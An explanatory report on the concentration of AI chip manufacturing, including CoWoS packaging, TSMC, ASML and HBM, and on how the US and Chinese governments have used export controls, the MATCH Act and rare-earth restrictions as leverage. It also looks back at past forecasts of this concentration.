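Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Makers of phone and computer processors used most of the remaining logic, so AI companies could in principle have outbid them for more, but there was hardly any CoWoS capacity or HBM left to buy. Epoch AI inferred chip sales from company revenues and estimated the yields, but moderate errors would not explain the gap between 90 and 12 percent.

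By 2026, logic chips were scarce as well. In September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's two newest nodes and its packaging were all in short supply. Adding packaging capacity alone would therefore raise accelerator output less than it would have a year earlier.

The shortage has been hard to predict. In 2025, the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES considered a shortage unlikely in 2026 because US export restrictions would reduce sales to China while packagers were adding capacity. But in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei said tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. Investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected the shortfall to halve from its June level to about 10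 percent of demand by the end of 2026.

### Who has reserved the capacity

Nvidia has reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* puts this at more than half of TSMC's output, with Broadcom and AMD the next largest customers. If TSMC's monthly capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 135,000 wafers during the year, it can process about 1.23 million, and Nvidia's bookings would take roughly two thirds of them.

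An earlier forecast, from Morgan Stanley in July 2025, was much lower. The bank expected Nvidia to need 595,000 wafers in 2026, about 510,000 of them from TSMC, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). It also expected a smaller total market of about a million wafers, so later growth in orders probably explains some of the difference. Neither figure comes from Nvidia or TSMC.

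These reservations make it hard for a new accelerator designer to grow, even with a good chip and enough money. But each company's share of capacity does change. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall, because AI agents need more general-purpose processors.

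### Why TSMC does most of the work

TSMC makes nearly all the logic chips, so it can move them straight to its own packaging lines. It also takes responsibility for the finished package. When different companies make the logic, make the memory and join them together, each can blame the others if a package fails, and the customer may have to pay for all the parts. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* (2026) attributes TSMC's lead over Intel to this complete service and to its high yields.

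The usual figure for TSMC's share is about 90 percent, which Akimitsu used for his concentration index of 8,100. Other estimates are lower. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that TSMC would package 86 percent of Nvidia's wafers. DIGITIMES forecast that 28 percent of world capacity in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like", meaning that it uses technologies similar to CoWoS. If other companies own all of that, TSMC would have 72 percent of capacity, but its share of finished accelerators could be higher because spare capacity elsewhere may be less suitable for them.

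A single market share figure also omits how much of the work TSMC contracts out. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor have long attached interposers to substrates under licence from TSMC. According to TrendForce, TSMC has now decided to let them do much more of the harder first step. This relieves the shortage, but production still depends on TSMC because it owns the process.

Customers could reduce that dependence by buying finished logic wafers from TSMC and sending them directly to ASE or SPIL for all the packaging. Both companies are building their own lines for the first step, with backing from customers such as AMD. Some designers, then, are willing to divide responsibility between companies rather than wait.

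### What the rivals offer

| Company | Technology | How it connects the chips | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | EMIB-T | Small silicon bridges inside the substrate | Preparing high-volume production for 2027 |
| Samsung | I-Cube | Interposer, similar to CoWoS | Makes logic and HBM too, but has few accelerator customers |
| ASE and SPIL | FOCoS, FOEB | Thin layers of wiring, some with silicon bridges | Adding lines for the whole process |
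| Amkor | S-SWIFT | Thin layers of wiring | Also works for TSMC under licence |

Intel is the most serious challenger for large accelerators. EMIB needs no full-size interposer, so TrendForce expects it to cost less than CoWoS if the two have similar yields. How similar they need to be depends on the value of the parts:

cost per good package = (cost of parts + cost of packaging) ÷ yield

Suppose the chips and memory in a package cost $5,000, and packaging them costs $1,000 with CoWoS or $700 with Intel's EMIB. With a yield of 98 percent, each good CoWoS package costs $6,122. With a yield of 90 percent, each good EMIB package costs $6,333, even though the packaging work is 30 percent cheaper. Intel would need a yield of about 93 percent to break even. These prices are invented, but a small difference in yield matters more when the parts are more valuable.

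Intel plans packages more than eight times the reticle limit in 2026 and more than twelve times by 2028, close to TSMC's plans, but it has not yet shown that it can make them reliably in large numbers. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that Wei told investors in October that no other company was mass-producing packages even five times the limit. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but Intel itself does not plan its main production increase until 2027.

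Samsung is the only company that can make the logic, the HBM and the package, which should in theory give it an advantage. But customers choose a foundry mainly for its logic process, and Samsung's is behind TSMC's. ASE and Amkor make neither logic nor memory, so they can't take responsibility for the whole product.

### The film and boards from Japan

All these packagers depend on a smaller group of suppliers for the substrate. An insulating film separates the substrate's layers of wiring, and nearly all of it comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company best known for food seasonings. Ibiden, also Japanese, is a leading maker of substrates for AI accelerators, though Unimicron of Taiwan and several others make them too.

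As with gallium, the danger is losing access to the film rather than paying more for it. A packager would have to test any replacement for months to make sure it didn't warp or crack. Switching from CoWoS to EMIB would not reduce this dependence and would probably increase the demands on substrate makers, who have to build Intel's silicon bridges into the substrate.

### Is packaging easier to enter?

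Packaging looks considerably easier to enter than EUV lithography or leading-edge logic. Several companies already have working packaging technology, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines. Chen reports delivery times of at least seven to nine months for packaging equipment, while TSMC says a new logic node takes five to seven years to develop and bring into high-volume production. Packaging also seems to require less investment. TSMC plans to spend 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 investment budget on advanced logic and 10 to 20 percent, or at most about $13 billion, on packaging, testing, masks and other items.

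Adding packaging capacity takes more than buying machines. A designer has to choose the packaging technology early because it affects where the contacts go on the logic chip, and switching later means redesigning and retesting. A new packager also still needs logic chips to package. Wei welcomed EMIB in July partly because more packaging capacity at other companies would let TSMC sell more wafers. Moving orders to ASE would make the market less concentrated by company but leave much of the work in Taiwan.

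CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026) reports that TSMC is developing other packaging options that should be mature in about a year. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving opportunities to others. TSMC was also reportedly considering a 20 percent price increase for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). An increase that large would be easier to sustain if customers still had few alternatives.

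Orders placed during a shortage are weak evidence that the concentration is temporary, because customers may be sending rivals the work that TSMC can't take. Better evidence would be two companies packaging the same leading accelerator in large numbers with similar yields, or a designer staying with Intel or ASE after TSMC has spare capacity. Neither has happened yet. Intel's first large EMIB-T orders in 2027 will be an early test. TSMC's planned expansion to 260,000 wafers a month by 2028 may show how many customers return when they no longer have to wait.

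## How did governments turn concentration into control over AI chips?

The United States has had more influence than any other government over whether TSMC, ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix may supply China, even though none of them is American. Every advanced fab uses American machines, and US law imposes requirements on foreign companies that use them.

### Power over a central supplier

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) gave this kind of power its usual name. They argue that global networks tend to develop hubs that nearly everyone else depends on. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off an adversary, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard can watch every cell.

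Farrell and Newman tested the idea on international bank messages and the internet. The United States and its allies could make the bank messaging network hand over data and exclude other countries' banks. On the internet, the United States could collect information, but it had no institutions that could order companies to cut another country off. So a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub within its reach. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains mostly in passing, with a footnote citing a news report about Huawei.

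Earlier scholars, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected lopsided networks to even out as other countries filled the gaps. Much of the disagreement about chips is over how long that takes. ASML's EUV programme took 22 years to result in commercial products, so a government that can block EUV sales may have many years to use that power before a substitute appears.

The United States already had the institutions to control chip exports. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can require a licence for a sale and then refuse to grant it. BIS also learns the buyer and the intended use from each application. Under a rule from January 2025, it presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company attests that it is not. Foundries also have to report on some of the designers they work for.

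### How a US rule stopped a chip made in Taiwan

Huawei released its Ascend 910 accelerator in 2019. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the main chip in China, and TSMC made it in Taiwan on a 7 nm process.

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to deal with. The listing applied only to goods covered by US export law, mainly American goods, plus foreign goods if controlled American content made up more than 25 percent of their value. TSMC used American machines to make the Ascend chip, but the machines didn't count as content because they stayed in the fab, so TSMC could legally keep supplying Huawei.

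In May 2020 the United States closed this gap by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The new version covered a foreign-made chip if it met two conditions:

- Huawei or one of its listed subsidiaries had designed it.
- The fab's main equipment was itself a product of US technology.

The rule covered the Ascend chip because HiSilicon had designed it and TSMC etched, coated and inspected its wafers with machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. TSMC now needed an American licence to send the chip from Taiwan to China. In August 2020 the United States extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed, so Huawei couldn't get around it by buying a similar chip from a designer such as MediaTek of Taiwan. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments in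 September, although Huawei had been one of its largest customers.

The rule was effective because both chipmaking and toolmaking were concentrated. Samsung was the only other foundry that could make such chips in volume, and it used American machines too. TSMC could not equip a new fab without American suppliers, so it had a strong reason to comply. If more foundries had offered 7 nm chips in 2020, and one had used no American tools, Huawei could have moved its orders there.

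### From one company to a whole country

The table lists the main steps up to 2024.

| Date | Government | What it restricted | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | ASML's first EUV sale to China | China's leading foundry, SMIC |
| May 2019 | United States | American goods and software | Huawei |
| May and August 2020 | United States | Foreign chips made with American tools | Huawei |
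| December 2020 | United States | American goods, especially tools for 10 nm and below | SMIC |
| October 2022 | United States | Powerful AI accelerators; tools and American staff for advanced fabs | All of China |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, Netherlands | Chipmaking tools, including newer immersion DUV machines | Mainly China |
| October 2023 | United States | Accelerators that Nvidia had redesigned to avoid the 2022 limits | All of China |
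| December 2024 | United States | HBM and more types of tools | All of China |

The United States reportedly could not use its own law to block the sale of an EUV machine because the machine had too little American content, so it had to persuade the Dutch government to act. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch stopped the sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure.

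American officials imposed the early measures against Huawei mainly over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran and fears that China could spy through the company's telephone network equipment, rather than over AI. The rule still hurt Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips because it covered all of the company's chips.

AI became a central purpose of US export controls in October 2022. The new rules applied to every buyer in China and defined the restricted accelerators by their capabilities. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. The rules also covered tools for Chinese fabs making logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or DRAM at 18 nm and below. Americans now needed a licence to support production at those fabs,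 so American toolmakers withdrew their engineers.

This left American toolmakers at a disadvantage, since ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell to customers the Americans had lost. Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose similar controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September with newer immersion machines. The Dutch added two older immersion models in 2024, though these could still be sold with a licence. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and now probably have more than 300 running.

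In December 2024, the United States restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the part of an accelerator that a Chinese foundry can't make. SMIC could produce logic chips for Huawei, but each accelerator also needed HBM. The controls covered memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of area. An HBM3E stack delivers about 10, and every stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea, but they use American tools, so the foreign direct product rule covered them as it had covered TSMC.

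### What the rules measure

Since 2023 US rules have rated accelerators mainly by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The 2022 rule, which used a similar calculation, restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The second test targeted the training of large models, in which thousands of chips constantly share results.

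Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but slower connections. In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection test and added limits for less powerful chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its kind.

The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100, but its memory was faster, delivering 4 terabytes a second. This made it well suited to running language models, though poor at training them. Regulators had written the rules mainly with training in mind. As running models came to use more of the world's AI compute, governments began to control memory too. The HBM rule was one result, and in April 2025 the United States also began to require licences for accelerators with the H20's memory bandwidth.

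### Why Washington began to allow sales again

That restriction on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would license sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from them. The administration had also scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from President Biden's last days in office to limit exports of AI chips to most of the world.

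In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Under a rule that followed in January 2026, BIS considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips must pass a test by an independent laboratory in the United States, and for each product, a company can't ship more than half as much computing power to China as it sells to American customers. The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips arrive for testing, which avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

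| Nvidia chip | TPP | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Legal until April 2025; licences available again from July 2025 |
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted in October 2022; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Restricted from its launch; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | Above the January 2026 limits |

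The H200's score is almost seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had restricted nine months before. Administration officials argued that the United States gains more by selling to China than by refusing, because sales keep developers there dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted them to become addicted to it. But this argument depends on Chinese companies buying the chips, which Washington can't make them do. In 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from ordering the H20.

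Controls on chipmaking machines did not loosen in the same way. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* describes American restrictions on tools for advanced logic and memory, with stricter licensing for particular Chinese companies and fabs, and the Dutch ban on EUV exports. The HBM controls also apply. A Chinese AI company may therefore be able to buy a finished H200 while Huawei can't buy the HBM or EUV machines to build a competing chip. This fits the administration's aim of keeping China dependent, though it also reflects separate decisions by several governments.

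### What the MATCH Act would change

Members of Congress from both parties want to tighten the equipment controls and leave officials less freedom to grant exceptions. They introduced the MATCH Act in both houses in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would require the US government to seek three things from allies that make chipmaking tools:

- a ban on selling immersion DUV machines, and some other tools, to nearly all of China
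- a ban on selling almost any equipment to fabs that make advanced chips or belong to named companies such as SMIC, CXMT and Huawei
- an end to servicing at those fabs, including repairs, software updates, training and remote advice

The other tools include those that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM, which CXMT would need. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's, would be exempt. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, with one possible 90-day extension. If a country did not comply, the US government would have to apply its own controls to that country's machines.

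To do this, the bill would greatly widen the reach of American law. It would remove the 25 percent threshold for these purposes and cover machines with any controlled American content. It would also cover machines containing any chip presumed to depend on American technology for its design or production. Almost every modern chip would qualify, and every lithography machine contains many chips. The United States could also restrict components, such as the light sources that ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego for both DUV and EUV machines.

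### The arguments over the bill

Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead Senate sponsor, argues that China uses front companies to get around restrictions on named firms, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). Officials examine each subsidiary separately under the Entity List and can approve licences. The bill would cover subsidiaries automatically and remove that discretion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

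Servicing may matter more than new sales because China already has so many chipmaking machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate tools and replace parts. Some experts it cites think the machines would stop working within a year without these staff, while the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) expects Huawei's fleet to become obsolete within a few years. These predictions are uncertain, partly because SMIC kept making 7 nm chips after American toolmakers withdrew their engineers in 2022, although it still had ASML's help with lithography. Critics cited by IO+ also think Chinese companies could learn to modify and copy the machines.

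ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the bill, replies that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and drive the company out of the market anyway.

ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, and IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk. JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The loss could be smaller than China's current share of sales because ASML could still sell some older types of machine there and expects sales elsewhere to grow.

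The Dutch government's main objection is that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, says allies should agree on controls through consultation. The licences for Nvidia have made Washington's position harder to defend. Critics in the Netherlands point out that an American company is allowed to sell advanced chips to China and share the proceeds with the US government, while ASML could lose the right to repair machines it has already sold.

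These objections may already have had some effect. Lawmakers dropped a nationwide ban on one type of etching tool after industry complained, though existing controls already kept Chinese companies from buying it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed adding a softer version of the whole bill to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give allies 240 days and require a licence for servicing instead of forbidding it. It also would not require officials to impose controls that allies do not match, which could weaken the threat behind the deadline.

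### The bill's status in December 2026

Supporters hoped to pass the MATCH Act as part of the defence bill because Congress approves one every year. In July, the Senate's package of amendments was expected to include the act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in exports of AI chips and ban sales of Nvidia's most advanced ones to China for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.

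By early December the MATCH Act had not become law. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, called the bill too broad and said it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington that week to argue against it. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chip technology to China. The White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official cited by 葉.

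### China uses the same kind of power

China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and their suppliers need. These include rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, such as those in the motors that position wafers in lithography machines. Akimitsu gives rare-earth processing a concentration index of 8,100 by country, the same as his figure for CoWoS by firm. China's power comes from its ability to refuse export licences for these materials, as other governments can for ASML's and TSMC's products.

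China has often used this power soon after a new Western control. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its rules on immersion machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. It banned exports of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced the HBM controls. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, this time in response to American tariffs.

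In October 2025 China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Companies outside China would need a Chinese licence to export products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would review applications case by case when the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, or for AI with possible military uses. A company could therefore need China's permission to ship a chip tool from Europe to Taiwan, just as Taiwanese chipmakers had needed US permission to supply Huawei.

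After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 30 October, China suspended its rare-earth rule for a year, before the main parts had taken effect. It also suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States, with the suspension lasting until 27 November 2026. In return, Washington suspended for a year a new rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The wider deal also covered tariffs and farm goods, so the rare-earth threat wasn't the only reason for Washington's concession on export controls, but it probably helped.

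China also had leverage over ordinary chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple, cheap chips for cars. It produces many of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 percent of its chips in China. When the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda had to cut production. The chips were worth little compared with an AI accelerator, but carmakers needed time to test and approve replacements. China then began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch suspended their intervention in November.

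Other countries could expand the supply of minerals besides gallium. Akimitsu finds that for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in reserves and highest in refining, so other countries could reduce it by building refineries, though that would take years.

China has also prepared for the MATCH Act. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Decrees it adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If the bill passes and ASML stops servicing its machines in China, China could punish the company for obeying American law.

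## Was the concentration foreseeable?

To predict today's chokepoints, someone would have had to foresee that few companies would survive at the crucial steps, which companies and countries would dominate, that governments would exploit their position, and that AI would depend on those companies. Many people predicted that the number of chipmakers would fall. Forecasts of the winners were mostly wrong, the best-known warning about governments was wrong about which country would be cut off, and hardly anyone connected chip factories with AI before the 2010s.

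### How many chipmakers would survive

Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, noticed that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled about every four years. This became known as Rock's law, and it implies fewer chipmakers unless the industry's sales grow just as fast. Over eight years the cost of a fab quadruples, so if sales only double, the industry can support half as many companies with a fab of their own.

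Rock's law overstated how fast fab costs would rise. Gwern's *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2003 article by Philip Ross, who pointed out that, by the law, a fab should have cost $10 billion by then. VLSI Research put the actual cost at $2 billion. The cost was lower partly because chipmakers had learned to process more wafers an hour. On Gwern's own figures, the cost of a fab rose from $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010, doubling about every seven years.

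Ross also argued that a $100 billion fab could make business sense if its transistors were cheaper than those from a $10 billion fab, though it might take a coalition of companies or even continents to pay for it. TSMC later outgrew smaller foundries in a similar way, using orders from many customers to cover its costs.

The Pentagon's outside advisers saw the same trend. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) described "irresistible pressures" towards huge, specialised foundries that share their costs among many customers. Its task force put the price of a new 65 nm fab at almost $3 billion and expected it to double with every second node. At that rate, a fab for 7 nm, six nodes later, would have cost $24 billion. In 2017, GlobalFoundries' chief executive estimated $10 billion to $12 billion, so the task force was right that the price would rise, but its projection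 was about twice too high.

Some of their other forecasts failed. They expected chipmakers to move to 450 mm wafers within about five years, which never happened. They also thought the typical chip company would soon leave even the design of its products to contractors, but Nvidia and AMD still design their own.

At least one prominent analyst did not foresee the concentration in memory. In 2009, Nam Hyung Kim predicted in IEEE Spectrum that DRAM would not shrink to two or three makers. That forecast had failed within four years, and the Chinese entrant he expected came five years late, but he was right that high profits would eventually attract a newcomer.

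By 2018 the trend in logic chips was obvious, yet GlobalFoundries' decision to abandon 7 nm still surprised many people. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School called it "quite a shocker" in an interview with Communications of the ACM. The analyst Kevin Krewell told Axios that foundries could master 7 nm and later nodes with enough time and talent, but that the cost was growing too fast for most owners. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who led the industry's technology roadmap, thought a company needed revenue of perhaps $30 billion a year to stay at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries' sales were about a fifth of that.

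Gargini wasn't worried, saying that two leading-edge makers would be sufficient and three would be great. So far he has been right that less competition would not slow the technology down, since chipmakers have gone from 7 nm to 2 nm. But having two foundries did not help Huawei in 2020, because American law applied to both. Shih was more concerned about location, and found it troubling for the United States that three TSMC fabs in Taiwan held so much of the world's advanced foundry capacity.

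### Why EUV was an unlikely winner

Predicting ASML's monopoly was harder than predicting that lithography would become concentrated, because it required first picking the right technology. VerWey collects several forecasts that show how difficult this was.

| Date | Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm | Reviewers of a Bell Labs research proposal | Chipmakers had reached the 90 nm node by 2005 |
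| 1997 | Three other technologies were more likely than EUV to succeed | Task force of SEMATECH, an American chip research consortium | None of the three entered mass production |
| Late 1990s | An EUV machine would be ready for fabs in 2004 | EUV LLC | The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019 |
| 2005 | Nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV | A conference speaker | ASML sold €11.6 billion of EUV machines in 2025 |
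| 2007 | Nikon would ship its first two EUV machines to Intel and a Japanese consortium | Nikon | Nikon gave up EUV a few years later |

The SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams. X-ray lithography placed the mask close to the wafer, with no optics in between, which made it hard to adjust the image to fit the layers already printed. Electron and ion beams could draw very fine patterns but were too slow for mass production. EUV's problems seemed just as bad at the time, even though those of the other three look decisive now.

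Pessimists about EUV had good evidence in 2005. The light source was too weak and wore out too quickly, nobody could reliably make masks without defects, and the mirrors deteriorated. Immersion lithography had also made EUV less urgent. Five years earlier, Diefendorff (2000), in *Extreme Lithography*, had written that scientists at the American laboratories appeared to have overcome many of the obstacles, but a product was still almost two decades away.

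This delay probably helped create the monopoly. ASML, Nikon and Canon were all promising customers EUV machines in the mid-2000s, and if the technology had been ready then, chipmakers might well have had three suppliers. Intel, which was EUV's largest backer and knew the companies well, was trying to ensure there would be more than one supplier. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to encourage Nikon to commit fully to EUV.

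People also worried about Japan rather than the Netherlands, where ASML is based. When the US energy secretary announced the American EUV programme in 1997, reporters first asked how he would keep it from helping Japanese toolmakers. That year a Commerce Department official said new lithography offered the United States a chance to regain leadership in world markets. American and Japanese companies both regarded the Netherlands as neutral ground, and their cooperation with European firms gave ASML an early advantage.

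Taiwan's dominance in foundry capacity was much easier to foresee than Hynix's later lead in memory for AI. Taiwan already had about two thirds of the world's foundry capacity by 2005, according to the Defense Science Board, which was more concerned about China's growing share. The board mentioned Hynix as a company that South Korea would not allow to fail, and whose banks had forgiven some of its debts.

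### The sale of the last American lithography maker

One person did predict ASML's monopoly. In October 2000 ASML announced it would buy Silicon Valley Group, the last American company making lithography machines. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, investigated the sale for 45 days and sent its recommendation to President George W. Bush.

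An American business group sent 650 copies of a videotape to congressional leaders and officials. On the tape, David Markle, the technology chief of Ultratech Stepper, warned that the sale of SVG to ASML would give ASML a monopoly on EUV machines, according to Semiconductor Digest's *ASML-SVG deal heads to US president* (2001). The group also said the sale would raise the machines' price.

Markle had an interest in the matter. Ultratech was one of the two American companies most likely to be able to build an EUV machine, and its president had proposed a separate venture to develop a prototype, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. The warning was less clearly right about how the monopoly would arise, since Nikon and Canon kept competing for years after the sale.

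In 2001 toolmakers quoted $15 million to $20 million for an EUV machine, and by 2010 ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million. Most or all of that increase came while Nikon was still developing its own EUV machine, so the difficulty of the technology probably explains more of it than the lack of competition does.

Officials reviewing ASML's purchase of Silicon Valley Group seem to have focused on precision optics rather than supply chain concentration. Silicon Valley Group owned Tinsley Laboratories, which polished optics, some of them for spy satellites. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) approved the sale on condition that ASML spend six months trying to sell Tinsley, or else run it under restrictions. ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001) gives Tinsley's revenue as $17 million a year, about 2 percent of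 Silicon Valley Group's total. The American chip industry's main association supported the deal.

The committee's recommendation was confidential, so it may have considered the danger of relying on one toolmaker without saying so publicly. The published condition protected only a particular military technology. That omission was understandable in 2001, because three large lithography companies would remain after the sale.

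Blocking the sale probably wouldn't have created an American EUV maker either. VerWey reports that Intel lobbied for the sale because it didn't believe Silicon Valley Group could deliver an EUV machine.

The sale also didn't end American influence over lithography. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* points out that the Netherlands would find it much harder to replace American customers and components than the United States would to manage without Dutch consent. Washington has since had more say than The Hague over which countries can buy the technology, although critics in 2001 feared that the United States would lose control of it.

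### Who would cut off whom

The Defense Science Board saw in 2005 that a country could use its control of chip supplies against another. It warned that as more capacity moved to Asia, a potential adversary might refuse to supply advanced chips to American companies. The board called this "reverse-ITAR", after the American regulations that restrict exports of weapons and military technology.

The board wrote that Japan had denied American chipmakers its best manufacturing tools in the late 1980s, and that the US government and industry had set up SEMATECH to rebuild their own supply. It thought a refusal to make chips for American customers would be much harder to overcome.

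An earthquake in 1999 stopped every factory in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwanese chipmaking, for up to several weeks. The board also warned that a worse one could cause a shortage lasting years, and that a war between China and Taiwan would have similar effects. Neither has happened so far.

The board was right that governments would exploit the concentration, but the United States was the first to do so on a large scale, against Huawei and then the rest of China. China's restrictions on gallium and rare earths come closer to what the board feared, though they affect materials rather than finished chips.

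American success would have been hard to predict from the board's own findings. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies had to agree unanimously before any of them could sell restricted technology to communist countries. In 1996 they replaced that system with the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which each government decides for itself what to export. A Chinese company that couldn't get an American chipmaking tool could often buy a similar one from Europe or Japan. Washington had asked other members several times to restrict such sales, and they had refused.

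In 2005 the board recommended separate agreements with the countries that made the tools. The United States got roughly this from the Netherlands and Japan in 2023. By then relations with China had worsened, but the market had also changed. In 2005 a Dutch refusal to sell China a lithography machine would have helped Nikon and Canon. When the Dutch held back an EUV machine in 2019, no other company sold them.

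### When people began to connect chips with AI

Most early warnings concerned military equipment such as radar, satellite navigation and secure communications. In 2012, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made one of the first detailed arguments that controlling chip factories could mean controlling AI. Gwern cites a similar, informal proposal by Anthony Berglas from 2009.

Gwern reasoned that some kinds of AI would need enormous computing power, which would require steadily better chips. Only a few companies could make those chips, in factories so large and expensive that they would be hard to hide or replace. A government, or several acting together, could therefore slow AI development by regulating the factories. Economies of scale would keep production concentrated even if governments interfered. Gwern also noted that the main factories were all in the United States or allied countries.

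Much of this has held up, but Gwern expected compute to matter most for brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software. Estimates of the computing power needed ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations a second, too wide a range to be much use for forecasting. Gwern thought AI built in other ways might need far less, so slowing progress in chips could favour it over emulation. The AI systems that now need so many chips are neural networks trained on data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The essay also considered slowing chip development worldwide, perhaps through the United Nations, whereas the United States has tried to hold back one country.

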